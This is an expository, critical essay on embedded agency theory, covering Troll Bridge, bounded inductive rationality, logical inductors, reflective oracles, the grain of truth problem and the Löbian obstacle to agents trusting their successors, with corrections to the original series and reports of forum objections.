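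He compared this to a chess player who sees that endangering the queen would force checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. After some argument, Demski conceded that it can be sensible to expect further mistakes after a move that looks foolish. But he still thought this crazy when the move looks foolish only because of those expected mistakes, and he began to base his case mainly on the probabilistic agent.

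Another commenter thought the agent's expectations were right only for an onlooker. Someone who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion, but the agent, while deciding, should consider only what crossing would cause. A third commenter replied that the agent is right about what kind of agent it is. It wants logical certainty, and it isn't the agent's fault that there is none. Demski said the dispute was over whether an agent may reasonably think that it controls PA's consistency, and reported that some supporters of proof-based decision theory say yes and call the problem unfair.

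The proof establishes what the agent does, but whether that is a mistake is a separate judgment. Refusing to cross seems defensible for the logical agent, because it has no way to weigh a small risk. The probabilistic agent is much harder to defend, because it can weigh risks and yet refuses to cross whatever the stakes. The problem is also artificial, and a troll redefined for each new agent is weaker evidence against any one design than a fixed problem would be. Demski acknowledged that Troll Bridge might be too hard.

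### Learning from the rewards one gets

Demski proposes that an agent should learn what its actions lead to by taking them, even where its expectations then conflict with a proof. An agent that had safely crossed many such bridges would go on crossing. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a general theory of agents that learn from the rewards they receive. The agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. The theory does not define a reward for the options the agent did not pick.

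The agent also considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward for it. It counts as a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice, and in these tests the hypothesis falls short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

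Suppose that in a repeated five-and-ten problem, taking the five gives a reward of 0.5 and taking the ten gives a reward of 1. One hypothesis always recommends the ten and promises 1. Every test of this hypothesis yields exactly 1, as promised, so the agent may estimate less than 1 only finitely often. Since the agent's estimates can't be too high on average, its average reward must approach 1, which requires taking the ten in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can efficiently pick out an option that guarantees a certain reward whenever it is taken, the agent's average reward will in the limit be at least that high.

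The proof that such agents exist uses an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and collects the reward. A small allowance ensures that every hypothesis can eventually afford another test. Garrabrant's rich trader would have no power here, because it cannot win an auction by predicting that the ten pays nothing, and there are no cancelled bets to protect it from losses. The agent needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses. Otherwise a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, always recommend a different action with a promised reward of 1, and never be tested.

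The theory also covers a choice that standard Bayesian theory can't handle. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first option, and 0 if it doesn't. An omniscient agent would know its own choice, and would therefore know that the other option pays more, so no agent can be both omniscient and optimal here. The learning agent learns to take the 0.5, because the other option pays 0 every time the agent tries it. When it bets on remote digits of π that it can't predict better than chance, it learns to treat them as coin flips.

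Oesterheld and colleagues considered maximizing expected utility with a logical inductor instead, but rejected this because of the difficulty Garrabrant had described. Random exploration would fix that difficulty, but they don't want rationality to require randomness. They also object to judging agents by regret, the gap between what an agent earned and what another action would have earned. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes the first action earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while one that always takes the second earns 0.25 with no regret. An agent that minimized regret would therefore earn less, because regret depends on the value of an action the agent never takes.

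These guarantees are all about averages in the limit, so they allow the agent to take the five for the first million rounds and are no guide to an agent that faces the choice once. The guarantee also doesn't cover the security guard if the interviewer can't foresee isolated lapses. A habitual thief who is honest for one round does not get the job, so a single round of honesty guarantees nothing. If the interviewer foresees every act, including the tests, honesty guarantees the wage and the theorem applies.

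### A problem of no particular algorithm

The first reply in the forum thread about how the agent proves "if P is provable, then I take the five" said that the core of the problem is how an agent reasons in a world where it takes the five, and that this problem is not specific to any formalization or algorithm. The commenter added that a breakdown is not inevitable, and that algorithms usually need to be changed before they can be tested this way.

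The reply is right that the difficulty is wider than Löb's theorem. Garrabrant's market and the cosmic ray both produce self-sustaining errors without it, and any agent that conditions on its own actions can run into division of zero by zero. Demski and Garrabrant say that in all these cases we can tell from outside what the other action would lead to, because we can put a different agent into the problem, but the agent inside can't view itself that way. They accept that counterfactuals may be something agents invent, but reply that intelligent agents still make decisions somehow, and nobody has explained how.

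But agents that face the same question don't necessarily fail in the same way. Whether an agent takes the five depends on details such as whether a market cancels its losing bets, and the learning agent reaches the ten without ever estimating what an untaken action would have paid. The reader in the thread asked how a particular program could prove a particular line, which can be answered only for specific programs.

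## Beliefs about mathematics and about a world that contains the believer

An agent that has to predict what a program will do, whether its own or somebody else's, needs beliefs about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer whose algorithm we know but whose output we don't. Its input might depend on a coin toss that we didn't see, which we can settle only by looking. Or the computer might report whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which we can settle by thinking but haven't worked out yet. Researchers call this second kind of uncertainty logical uncertainty.

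Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts, because it requires logical omniscience. If a particular digit of pi is 7, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. Demski and Garrabrant describe two obstacles to doing better: no computable distribution fits a rich theory, and beliefs updated on proofs oscillate wildly. They also describe two constructions that partly overcome the difficulty, logical inductors and reflective oracles.

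### No program computes the right probabilities

An assignment of probabilities to sentences is coherent with T if it obeys the laws of probability and gives every theorem of T probability 1. It therefore gives probability 0 to every sentence whose negation T proves. The negative result is that if T is consistent and contains PA, no program can compute the probability of every sentence under such an assignment, even to within 1/4.

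Suppose a program could. Its estimate would be above 3/4 for every theorem and below 1/4 for every refutable sentence. We could then build a sorter, S, that answers "yes" when the estimate is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. S would answer "yes" about all theorems and "no" about all refutable sentences, and its answers about the rest wouldn't matter. But Gödel's construction gives a sentence D that T proves equivalent to "S answers 'no' about D".

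- If S answers "no" about D, T can prove this by following the run of S step by step. T therefore proves D, and S should have answered "yes".
- If S answers "yes" about D, T can prove in the same way that S does not answer "no". T therefore refutes D, and S should have answered "no".

So no sorter exists, and neither does the program that would have supplied its estimates.

Demski drew a separate post about this result and its consequences in 2018, originally as a presentation for a reading group, and the series cites it in a footnote. One reader of the post thought that separating provable from refutable sentences was trivial, since one can search until one finds a proof of the sentence or of its negation. Another replied that the sorter must also answer for sentences that T neither proves nor refutes, and for those the search never ends. The post used "logical truth" to mean "provable sentence",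 which invited the confusion.

The result requires the theory to be rich. Demski and Garrabrant include this word when they first state the result, but when they recall it a few paragraphs later they speak of "all consequences of sound theories". Taken literally, the later version is false. Arithmetic with addition but without multiplication is sound, and a program can decide every sentence in its language, so giving the true ones probability 1 and the false ones 0 is both computable and coherent. The proof also needs only consistency, which is a weaker condition than soundness.

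The other condition is implicit in the word "computable", which here means that a program can calculate the probability to any precision we ask for. Logicians call a value limit-computable if a program can print an endless sequence of estimates that approach it, even if the program never reports how close the current estimate is. Coherent probabilities for sentences can be limit-computable, and Demski published a procedure for them in 2012. The series presents a choice between an uncomputable distribution and an inconsistent one, but a reasoner can in a sense have both, by moving through computable, incoherent stages towards a coherent limit that no program computes.

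### Driving a Bayesian up and down

The most obvious way to pass through such stages is to start with a computable prior and update it by Bayes' rule on each theorem someone proves. Demski and Garrabrant reject this because "beliefs wildly oscillate rather than approaching reasonable estimates", which they attribute to the prior containing no correct hypothesis. That explains why the beliefs might go wrong, but not why they would oscillate instead of settling on a wrong value. Demski's illustrated post gives the argument for the oscillation.

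Suppose T neither proves nor refutes a sentence A, and the Bayesian's prior rules out nothing consistent with T. An adversary wants to make the Bayesian doubt A while telling it only theorems. The adversary looks for a sentence B such that T proves A → B, but the prior gives B a probability of at most 1/2 given A. Learning A → B eliminates the cases in which A is true and B is false. These make up at least half of A's probability, while the cases in which A is false all remain, so the odds on A fall by at least half. For example, if A starts at 50% and B is exactly 50% likely given A, the update leaves weights of 25 for A and 50 for its negation, so A's probability drops to a third. Ten such theorems bring the odds from 1:1 to 1:1,024 or lower.

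The adversary can raise the probability of A again by using theorems of the form ¬A → B, where B is at most 50% likely if A is false. It can reverse direction any number of times, because a computable prior remains computable after updating on finitely many theorems.

The adversary can always find a suitable theorem, for the same reason that no sorter exists. If there were no suitable B, every consequence of A would have a probability above 1/2 given A, and every sentence that A refutes would have one below 1/2. Assuming these probabilities are fractions that a program can compute exactly, a program could then use them to separate the consequences of A from the sentences it refutes. But no program can do this, because T with A as an extra axiom is itself a consistent, rich theory.

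A reader of the post asked where the 1/2 comes from, correctly pointing out that learning A → B can lower the probability of A even when B is more than 1/2 likely given A. For example, if "A and B" has a probability of 50% and "A and not B" has 30%, then B is more than 60% likely given A, but learning A → B still lowers the probability of A from 80% to about 71%. The same happens whenever B is less than certain given A, though another reader noticed that the drawings seem to show otherwise. The bound of 1/2 guarantees a minimum reduction each time. Without it, the reductions could become ever smaller and add up to very little.

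The argument shows that for every such prior, some order of theorems makes its beliefs oscillate forever. It doesn't show that every order does, or that a prover listing theorems by proof length would. The illustrated series leaves out the adversary, so its readers may think the oscillation happens to anyone who learns mathematics by Bayes' rule, even without an adversary.

The series also leaves out the post's main result, which is positive. Sam Eisenstat found a prior that no adversary can drive up and down in this way. Imagine a process that draws sentences one at a time, at random, from a fixed distribution that gives every sentence some chance. It skips any sentence that contradicts the ones already drawn. Only contradictions that follow from words like "and", "not" and "if" count, and a program can check any finite list of sentences for these. After "A and B", for example, the process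 can't draw "not A", but it can draw a sentence that conflicts with A only by way of a clever proof. The Bayesian's probability for A is the chance that the process will draw A rather than "not A". When somebody proves a theorem, the Bayesian updates as if the process had just drawn it.

Suppose the distribution gives A a 1% chance and "not A" a 2% chance. As long as both are compatible with everything said so far, nature may state either one next, so the probability of A can't fall below 1% or rise above 98%. The adversary can still tell the Bayesian that A implies many improbable things, but the probability of A stays at or above 1% after each of these theorems.

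One reader objected that an adversary could still push A's probability up and down between the two limits. The adversary can do this for a while, but the swings die out. A finite set of sentences is so likely to come up that nature will almost certainly settle A before it says anything outside the set. These sentences have only finitely many possible combinations of truth values. Once the adversary has ruled out every combination it ever will, further theorems make almost no difference to A's probability.

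Another reader's objection is harder to answer. The sentences' chances of being drawn add up to at most 1, so no more than a hundred sentences can have a chance of 1% or more. For nearly all sentences, the two limits are so close to 0 and 1 that the temporary swings can be almost as wide as before. Observing theorems also changes the prior little. It still treats nature as drawing from the same distribution, even if every theorem so far has been of one type.

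The post shows that a complete proof can be given in drawings. Its readers could locate individual steps, question a constant, correct a wording and defend the conclusion against objections. One reader, who had already understood a one-sentence version of the result, found the pictures much more fun. Another wrote that the post, together with a second one by Demski, had convinced them that a Bayesian approach to knowledge can't work for embedded agents. But Eisenstat's prior is Bayesian and converges. The method that fails is the simpler one of starting with any computable prior and conditioning on the bare theorems.

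### Prices that no quick trader can exploit

Logical inductors avoid oscillation without being Bayesian. Demski and Garrabrant explain the idea through Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Only a reasoner who knows all the consequences of its beliefs can avoid every Dutch book, so the weaker demand is to avoid those that somebody could find by quick computation. The criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues makes this precise with four definitions:

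- A market is a program that gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 dollar on each day n. A share in a sentence is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75%.
- A deductive process is a program that publishes a growing list of theorems, for example all those with proofs of up to n characters by day n.
- A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day, in a time that grows at most like a fixed power of n. The strategy turns the prices so far into orders, and a small change in prices must lead to only a small change in the orders.
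- A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings never fall below some fixed limit but rise without limit. On each day, these are the values under every assignment of "true" and "false" that respects the logical connectives and the theorems published so far.

A market is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it. Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks some money until the theorem appears on the list, then gains 50 cents a day forever, so this market is not a logical inductor.

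The last definition uses assignments because some sentences are never proved or refuted. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if shares paid out only on proof, prices would measure provability and not truth. Suppose that T proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader who buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents has spent 5 dollars. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every remaining assignment, so the holdings are worth at least 10 dollars and the trader has made a profit, even though neither sentence will ever pay out.

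The rule about small changes prevents a problem with self-reference. Let χ be a sentence that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought χ below 50 cents and sold it at 50 or above would leave no price at which the market could settle. If the trader's orders have to change gradually with the price, there is a price in between at which it does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. They find prices at which a given trader doesn't trade, and then combine more and more traders into one.

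The prices of a logical inductor converge for every sentence. If a price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy low and sell high each time, making at least 20 cents per swing with no limit on the total profit. The limiting prices are also coherent with the theory. No program can compute them, and although the inductor's prices approach them, the inductor cannot compute how far away they still are.

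Demski's 2012 procedure already had a coherent limit, so convergence alone is not very impressive. Logical inductors can also assign high probability to theorems before they are proved. Suppose that a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers all inputs. For each n, the statement that its output on n is 0, 1 or 2 is a theorem, because running the program proves it, but this may take far longer than n days. Since a program can write these statements down quickly, the inductor's probability for the nth statement on day n approaches 1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks enough of Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the next ones.

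The theorem doesn't specify when this trust begins. Its proof shows that if the price of the nth statement fell below 99 cents on infinitely many days n, a trader could profit from this without limit. If this happened on only a million days, the trader's profit would be finite, which the criterion permits. A logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so the criterion guarantees nothing about its beliefs on any particular day. For example, it could price "1 + 1 = 3" at 99 cents for the first billion days.

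The algorithm in the paper is not that absurd, but Garrabrant and colleagues admit that its properties hold only in the limit or "with poor convergence bounds". They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They write in the abstract that an inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n, if such digits are hard to predict. Nobody has said how large n must be, which a reader can easily overlook. Demski and Garrabrant's label for logical induction, "an early attempt", is modest but doesn't indicate this gap.

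Garrabrant and colleagues explain that a computable procedure with a coherent limit can't always become certain of a general claim after seeing all its instances confirmed, though one might want it to. For example, if PA is consistent, then for each n it is a theorem of PA that no proof of up to n characters leads to a contradiction, so an inductor for PA comes to expect these statements to be true. But it never becomes certain that PA is consistent, because PA doesn't decide that sentence, and the limiting probability of any undecided sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1.

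*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists strong trust in their own reasoning among the advantages of logical inductors, which is relevant to trust in successors. The market that kept choosing the five dollars showed that the guarantees don't extend to acting on the prices.

### A true world outside the hypotheses

Oscillating beliefs are a special case of a problem that also affects beliefs about the physical world. Bayesian theory usually assumes realizability, which means that the prior gives the true world a nonzero probability. Emmy is too small to hold such a prior, or at least to work out its consequences.

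Some guarantees still hold. Suppose each prediction is penalized by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a prior gives a hypothesis weight w, the agent's total penalty exceeds that hypothesis's by at most log(1/w). With a weight of 1/1,024, the difference is at most 10 bits, however long the sequence and whatever produces it. (Demski and Garrabrant write the bound as log w, which is missing a minus sign.) They warn against saying that AIXI assumes a computable world, because the bound means that it predicts about as well as any computable predictor in any world.

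A reasoner can predict well in this sense even if its beliefs oscillate forever, its probabilities are badly calibrated or its conclusions about causes are wrong. Good predictions also don't ensure good actions. Demski and Garrabrant say that all existing proofs of AIXI's success as an agent assume realizability, and that nobody knows how well AIXI does without that assumption. The assumption fails for a world that contains AIXI itself, because AIXI's hypotheses are all computable in a sense in which AIXI is not.

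*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines what happens if AIXI nevertheless treats itself as part of the world. The original AIXI takes its own actions as given and predicts only what it will perceive. The paper's "joint AIXI" treats actions and percepts as a single sequence from one unknown source, so a hypothesis gains weight when it predicts the agent's own actions. Researchers had usually assumed that this design fails, but had not proved it.

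In a very simple test environment, the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and gets the same digit back. The original AIXI learns this pattern. But for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole series of correct echoes shrinks towards 0. Joint AIXI can therefore fail to learn a pattern that a person would see at once.

The failure is limited, though. Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next digit can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers never output another digit. If the agent rescales them to add up to 1, so that 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25, it learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. It is an open question whether this extends to environments with an element of chance. The proof of failure also relies on harmful actions that an adversary chose and no program can generate. Joint AIXI picks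 its own actions and may never pick these, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would behave badly in practice. The common claim that AIXI breaks down once it models itself has therefore been proved only for one version, in the worst case.

### A map that is part of its territory

Reflective oracles give an agent hypotheses that can include agents like itself. Demski and Garrabrant introduce them with a story about mapping a road that is still being built. The builders will look at the map and deliberately build a different route, so no map can be accurate. Demski and Garrabrant write that reflective oracles deal with such cases by randomizing.

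The oracle answers only one type of question, whether a given program gives a certain output with probability greater than p. The program may use randomness and may itself consult the oracle. If it outputs "left" with a probability of 70%, the oracle says yes for p = 50% and no for p = 90%. At p = 70%, the oracle may answer at random. A program can play the builders by asking whether it is more than 50% likely to output "left" and doing the opposite of what the answer suggests. If the true probability were above 50%, the oracle would say yes and the program would never output "left". If it were below 50%, the oracle would say no and the program would always output "left". The probability must therefore be exactly 50%, where the oracle may answer by tossing a fair coin, so that the program outputs "left" half the time. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used a fixed-point theorem to show that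 one oracle can answer all such questions without contradicting itself.

So an accurate map exists, but it gives only the probabilities of what will happen. Reflective oracles also can't determine whether a program that can call them will halt, even though Demski and Garrabrant introduce these oracles through the halting problem. If a program might run for ever, the oracle divides the probability that it never halts among the possible outputs and answers as if the program always produced one.

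Reflective oracles matter most for the grain of truth problem, a question from game theory. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players who repeat a game forever learn to play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Their theorem requires each player to give nonzero probability to what the others actually do. The players therefore need a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

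Small sets of this kind are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one consists of the strategies that cooperate until a fixed round or until anyone defects, and then defect for ever. For large sets, researchers mostly proved impossibility results. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that the set of all strategies computable with a reflective oracle is large enough. A player can use the oracle to estimate the value of each action as precisely as it likes. Estimates can't settle exact ties, but the player can let the oracle break them, since tied actions are equally good.

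They prove two main results about such players:

- If the players know the game, repeat it for ever and act on Bayesian beliefs about all these strategies, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium.
- If they know only that the game is computable, suitable strategies still exist. For any ε above zero, the probability that each player is within ε of the best it could do against the others approaches 1. These players use Thompson sampling, which means that they pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act for a while as if it were true.

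In the game of matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player who can predict the opponent better than chance has an advantage, so in equilibrium both play at random. Bayesian players have no reason of their own to randomize, but with a reflective oracle their play comes to look random, as in the equilibrium.

Demski and Garrabrant already called reflective oracles "a very general solution" to the grain of truth problem, and referred to the 2016 paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein for the details. In the 2025 paper, Leike, Taylor and their coauthors write that the 2016 paper did not "fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. The 2016 paper had concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling. For ordinary Bayesian players in a known game, the informal claim was therefore correct but was not proved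 until several years later.

The proof also requires all players to consult the same oracle, a condition the series doesn't mention. There are many reflective oracles, and their answers may differ where the rules allow more than one. Players who share an oracle have in effect already agreed on how to resolve their predictions of each other. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that equilibria arise naturally at least insofar as a common oracle is natural.

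Demski and Garrabrant concede that the most serious limitation is that agents with reflective oracles need unlimited computing power and know all the consequences of their beliefs. The newer work eases this a little by showing that the answers of at least one reflective oracle are limit-computable, as are the strategies in the second result. A real program could therefore approximate them but, like a logical inductor, could never determine how good its current approximation was. Wyeth and Hutter consider AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated model of an embedded agent. They say its serious limitation is that, with unbounded computation, it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

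### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) moves further toward joint AIXI. Its agents hold beliefs about whole "universes", each of which includes the agent's own behaviour, and they predict their own actions along with everything else. The paper, written mostly by researchers at Google, cites Demski and Garrabrant's text for the idea that an agent should model itself as part of its environment. It uses reflective oracles to ensure that the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses.

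Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about others. When two copies of the same program play the prisoner's dilemma, each expects the other to act as it does, so each expects more reward from cooperating than from defecting. The agent expects some similarity from the start, without reading the other's code, because its prior favours simple universes and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

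Meulemans and colleagues prove that if each agent's hypotheses include the true universe, their agents converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this state, each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions and those of others are connected. Because the equilibrium is subjective, an agent that never defects may still be wrong about what would happen if it did. The same kind of mistaken belief let other agents go on taking the five dollars.

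"Embedded" also has a narrower meaning here than in the illustrated series. Like Emmy, these agents think about themselves as part of the world. But the proofs about them require a prior that includes the true universe. Emmy is too small to hold such a prior, and the construction that provides one relies on an oracle that no computer can fully implement.

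## Vingean reflection and the Löbian obstacle

Demski and Garrabrant explain Vingean reflection, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, with the example of someone about to visit a new city. She may plan the driving route, but not each step along the way. She expects her future self to manage the steps, though she can't say now what that self will do. By their criterion, an agent should be able to trust its future self to apply its intelligence to the agent's goals, without being able to predict exactly what the future self will do.

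The criterion would be easy to meet without its last clause. An agent that could work out all of its successor's actions in advance could check them one by one. But such an agent would already be as smart as its successor, as MIRI points out in the abstract published with its 2015 report. A self-improving agent therefore has to reason about smarter successors in abstract terms, which MIRI calls the Vingean principle.

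LessWrong's wiki entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched possible continuations of a game, and from this they concluded that it was trying to win and was good at it. The principle allows some prediction, since anyone who follows chess can foresee a forced move.

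Standard decision theory cannot represent such abstract trust. A Bayesian agent is logically omniscient, so if it knows that its future self will act rationally, it also knows every step that self will take. Updateless decision theory demands even more of the earlier, less capable self, which has to choose a response to everything it might observe. With two actions and ten possible observations, it has to compare 1,024 policies, while an agent that waits for the observation compares two actions. MIRI's researchers therefore turned to agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. They wrote that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but called this the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

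### A proposer and a verifier

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe such an agent, which makes one observation and takes one action. A fallback policy gives it a default action, such as doing nothing, for every observation. A component called the suggester, which can be any program, even an untrusted one, looks for a better action. It outputs an action together with a proof, in a theory T such as ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory), that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback action otherwise.

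An action is safe here if it does at least as well as the fallback, so a safe action can still be terrible if the fallback is terrible. If T proves only true sentences, everything the agent does is safe, however foolish or hostile the suggester is. The designers supply the expected utility as a fixed function of observation and action, so even actions the agent doesn't take have definite values. The spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem therefore don't arise.

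Now suppose that the suggester proposes a change to the agent's own code. At the next step a successor will act, with the same design, a verifier that also accepts proofs in T, and perhaps a much better suggester. Fallenstein and Soares assume that T proves two things about the situation:

- The expected utility of the change is the average of what the successor's actions will yield, weighted by the probability of each observation. (The average has an extra term for the case in which something breaks down the boundary between agent and world, so that the successor no longer observes and acts in the usual way.)
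- If the successor always took its own fallback action, the result would be at least as good as the old agent's fallback.

The agent can then approve the change if T also proves that the successor will only do things that are safe, this time by comparison with the successor's own fallback. The natural argument has four lines:

1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe, or if the action is its fallback. This is in the successor's code.
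2. The fallback is safe, because it is as good as itself.
3. For every action, if T proves that the action is safe, then it is safe.
4. So everything the successor does is safe.

The designers used the same argument to justify the original agent. T can carry out lines 1 and 2 but fails at line 3, and this failure is called the Löbian obstacle. Line 3 consists of instances of the reflection schema, "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, T proves such an instance only if it also proves P. If T proved line 3 for every action, it would therefore prove that every action is safe. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, the successor's fallback would then be the worst of all possible policies.

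### A kitchen with a dangerous button

An example from a forum discussion of the obstacle helps show which instances are missing. A robot arm in a closed box bakes cakes. The box also contains a big red button that kills a puppy, and a safety module vetoes any plan that might press it. Suppose the module accepts a plan only with a proof in T that the plan is safe. Suppose also that T is consistent and proves, from a description of the box, that pressing the button is unsafe.

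For a harmless action such as whisking eggs, T proves "whisking is safe", so it also proves line 3 for whisking, but the agent learns nothing new from it. For pressing the button, line 3 is the sentence "if T proves that pressing is safe, then pressing is safe". Since T proves that pressing is not safe, this is equivalent in T to "T does not prove that pressing is safe", which a consistent T can't prove. The parent knows that pressing is harmful and that its successor will press only on a proof of safety, yet it can't conclude that the successor won't press.

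No other argument can work for a successor that is sure to press the button if a safety proof exists. A proof in T that this successor never presses the button would also prove that no safety proof exists, which T can't prove. The parent may succeed with other successors. For example, if the arm is too short to reach the button, T can prove without line 3 that the button stays up.

An agent faces the problem even if it never modifies itself. Demski and Garrabrant write that an embedded agent's future self is just another part of its environment, so building a successor that shares its goals is not deeply different from keeping its own goals over time. Fallenstein and Soares treat an agent that leaves itself unchanged as one that rewrites itself into an identical agent.

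They apply this to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that rewriting is better than not rewriting. In their terms, its fallback is to carry on as the same machine. A Gödel machine can't show that a new machine with the same theory would be safe. It also can't prove that any rewrite does strictly better than carrying on, because it can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could accept a proof in favour of any policy, and might by luck accept the best one.

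The model in the forum post *a simple model of the loebstacle* has no suggester. Each agent in an endless sequence can continue, quit or explode, and should continue if none of its successors explode. Each agent goes through pairs of an action and a utility, starting with the highest utility, and takes the first action that PA proves will yield at least that utility. Ideally, the agents would continue forever. But to justify continuing, an agent needs to know something about all the later agents, which also rely on PA.

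### Which trust makes a theory inconsistent

Demski and Garrabrant summarize the obstacle by saying that agents with faith in a future self "because they trust the output of their own reasoning are inconsistent". Taken literally, this would mean that nearly everyone who makes plans is inconsistent.

A theory that proves its own reflection schema is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares note that one can construct such a theory. Gödel's method for self-referring sentences lets one add to ZFC an axiom schema about the proofs of the enlarged theory itself. The enlarged theory proves every statement, including "pressing the button is safe". An agent that used this theory would still behave well as long as its suggester offered only good actions. But its verifier would no longer provide any protection, because it would accept a bad action as soon as the suggester found a proof that the action was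 safe.

"Trust" also has a special meaning in the summary, namely that T proves "if P is provable, then P" for every sentence P, or at least for every sentence about the safety of an action. Much of what people ordinarily call trusting their reasoning requires less. Given a proof of P, T proves P without this schema. The verifier is code that moves the arm when a proof checks out, and it works whether or not T proves anything about its own reliability. The designers can have their own grounds for believing that T is sound.

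Soares's 2013 walkthrough of the tiling draft has a better slogan, that no system can trust its own proofs until it witnesses them, which makes clear that the problem concerns proofs nobody has seen yet. In his more formal version, he mistakenly writes that T can go from "φ has a proof" to φ only if φ is true. The correct condition is that T proves φ. If T is sound, "T is consistent" is a counterexample, because it is true but T doesn't prove it.

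*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) shows how far a system can get by checking one proof at a time. It describes programming-language interpreters that can modify themselves while running. A proposer, which may be a language model, submits a change along with a proof, and a small program called the gate accepts the change only if the proof is valid. In one case, the proof must show that existing programs keep their results. The gate accepts a change that lets numbers act as multipliers, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 and (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

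Each change comes with its own proof, so the gate can check the proof before accepting the change. The parent of a new agent has to trust proofs it hasn't seen, because it approves the successor before the successor has proved anything. The interpreter can also change the gate's rules, but only through another gate one level up. Amin lists the proof theory of such repeated reflection as an open question.

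### Stronger, weaker and smarter

Earlier in the text version, Demski and Garrabrant describe the obstacle as "making it impossible to consistently trust reasoning systems that are more powerful than you". If "powerful" refers to logical strength, meaning how much a theory proves, this is correct but omits the most important case, a successor of equal strength. The successor in the four-line argument uses the same theory as its parent, and the parent already can't approve it. Soares's walkthrough correctly says that logical systems don't trust themselves or any system of equal strength.

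A parent can approve a successor that uses a sufficiently weaker theory. ZFC proves the whole reflection schema for PA, so a parent that uses ZFC can complete the argument for a successor that accepts only proofs in PA, with "PA proves" replacing "T proves" in lines 1 and 3. This requires that the language of arithmetic can express the safety of an action.

A theory can be stronger than PA without proving PA's whole reflection schema. PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent is one example. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) worked out a case where the stronger theory does succeed, by formalizing a copy of HOL, a higher-order logic that proof-checking software uses, inside HOL itself. With an additional assumption, the outer logic proves that everything the inner one proves is true. They aimed to make this assumption equivalent to the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinity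 so large that ZFC can't prove it exists.

In everyday speech, though, a more powerful reasoner is a more intelligent one, and the sentence is wrong in that sense. Suppose a parent uses ZFC, runs on an old computer and considers one proposal an hour. Its successor uses PA, considers a million proposals a second, and has a suggester that is far better at finding good plans. The successor is the weaker reasoner in the logician's sense but would outperform its parent at almost any practical task. The parent can still approve it, because the obstacle restricts only the theory in which the verifier accepts proofs, not the successor's speed or ingenuity.

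An agent limited to the weaker theory would, however, miss some truths that its parent knows. Soares illustrates this with the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whatever her strategy. PA proves this for hydras of each particular height, but doesn't prove the general statement about all heights.

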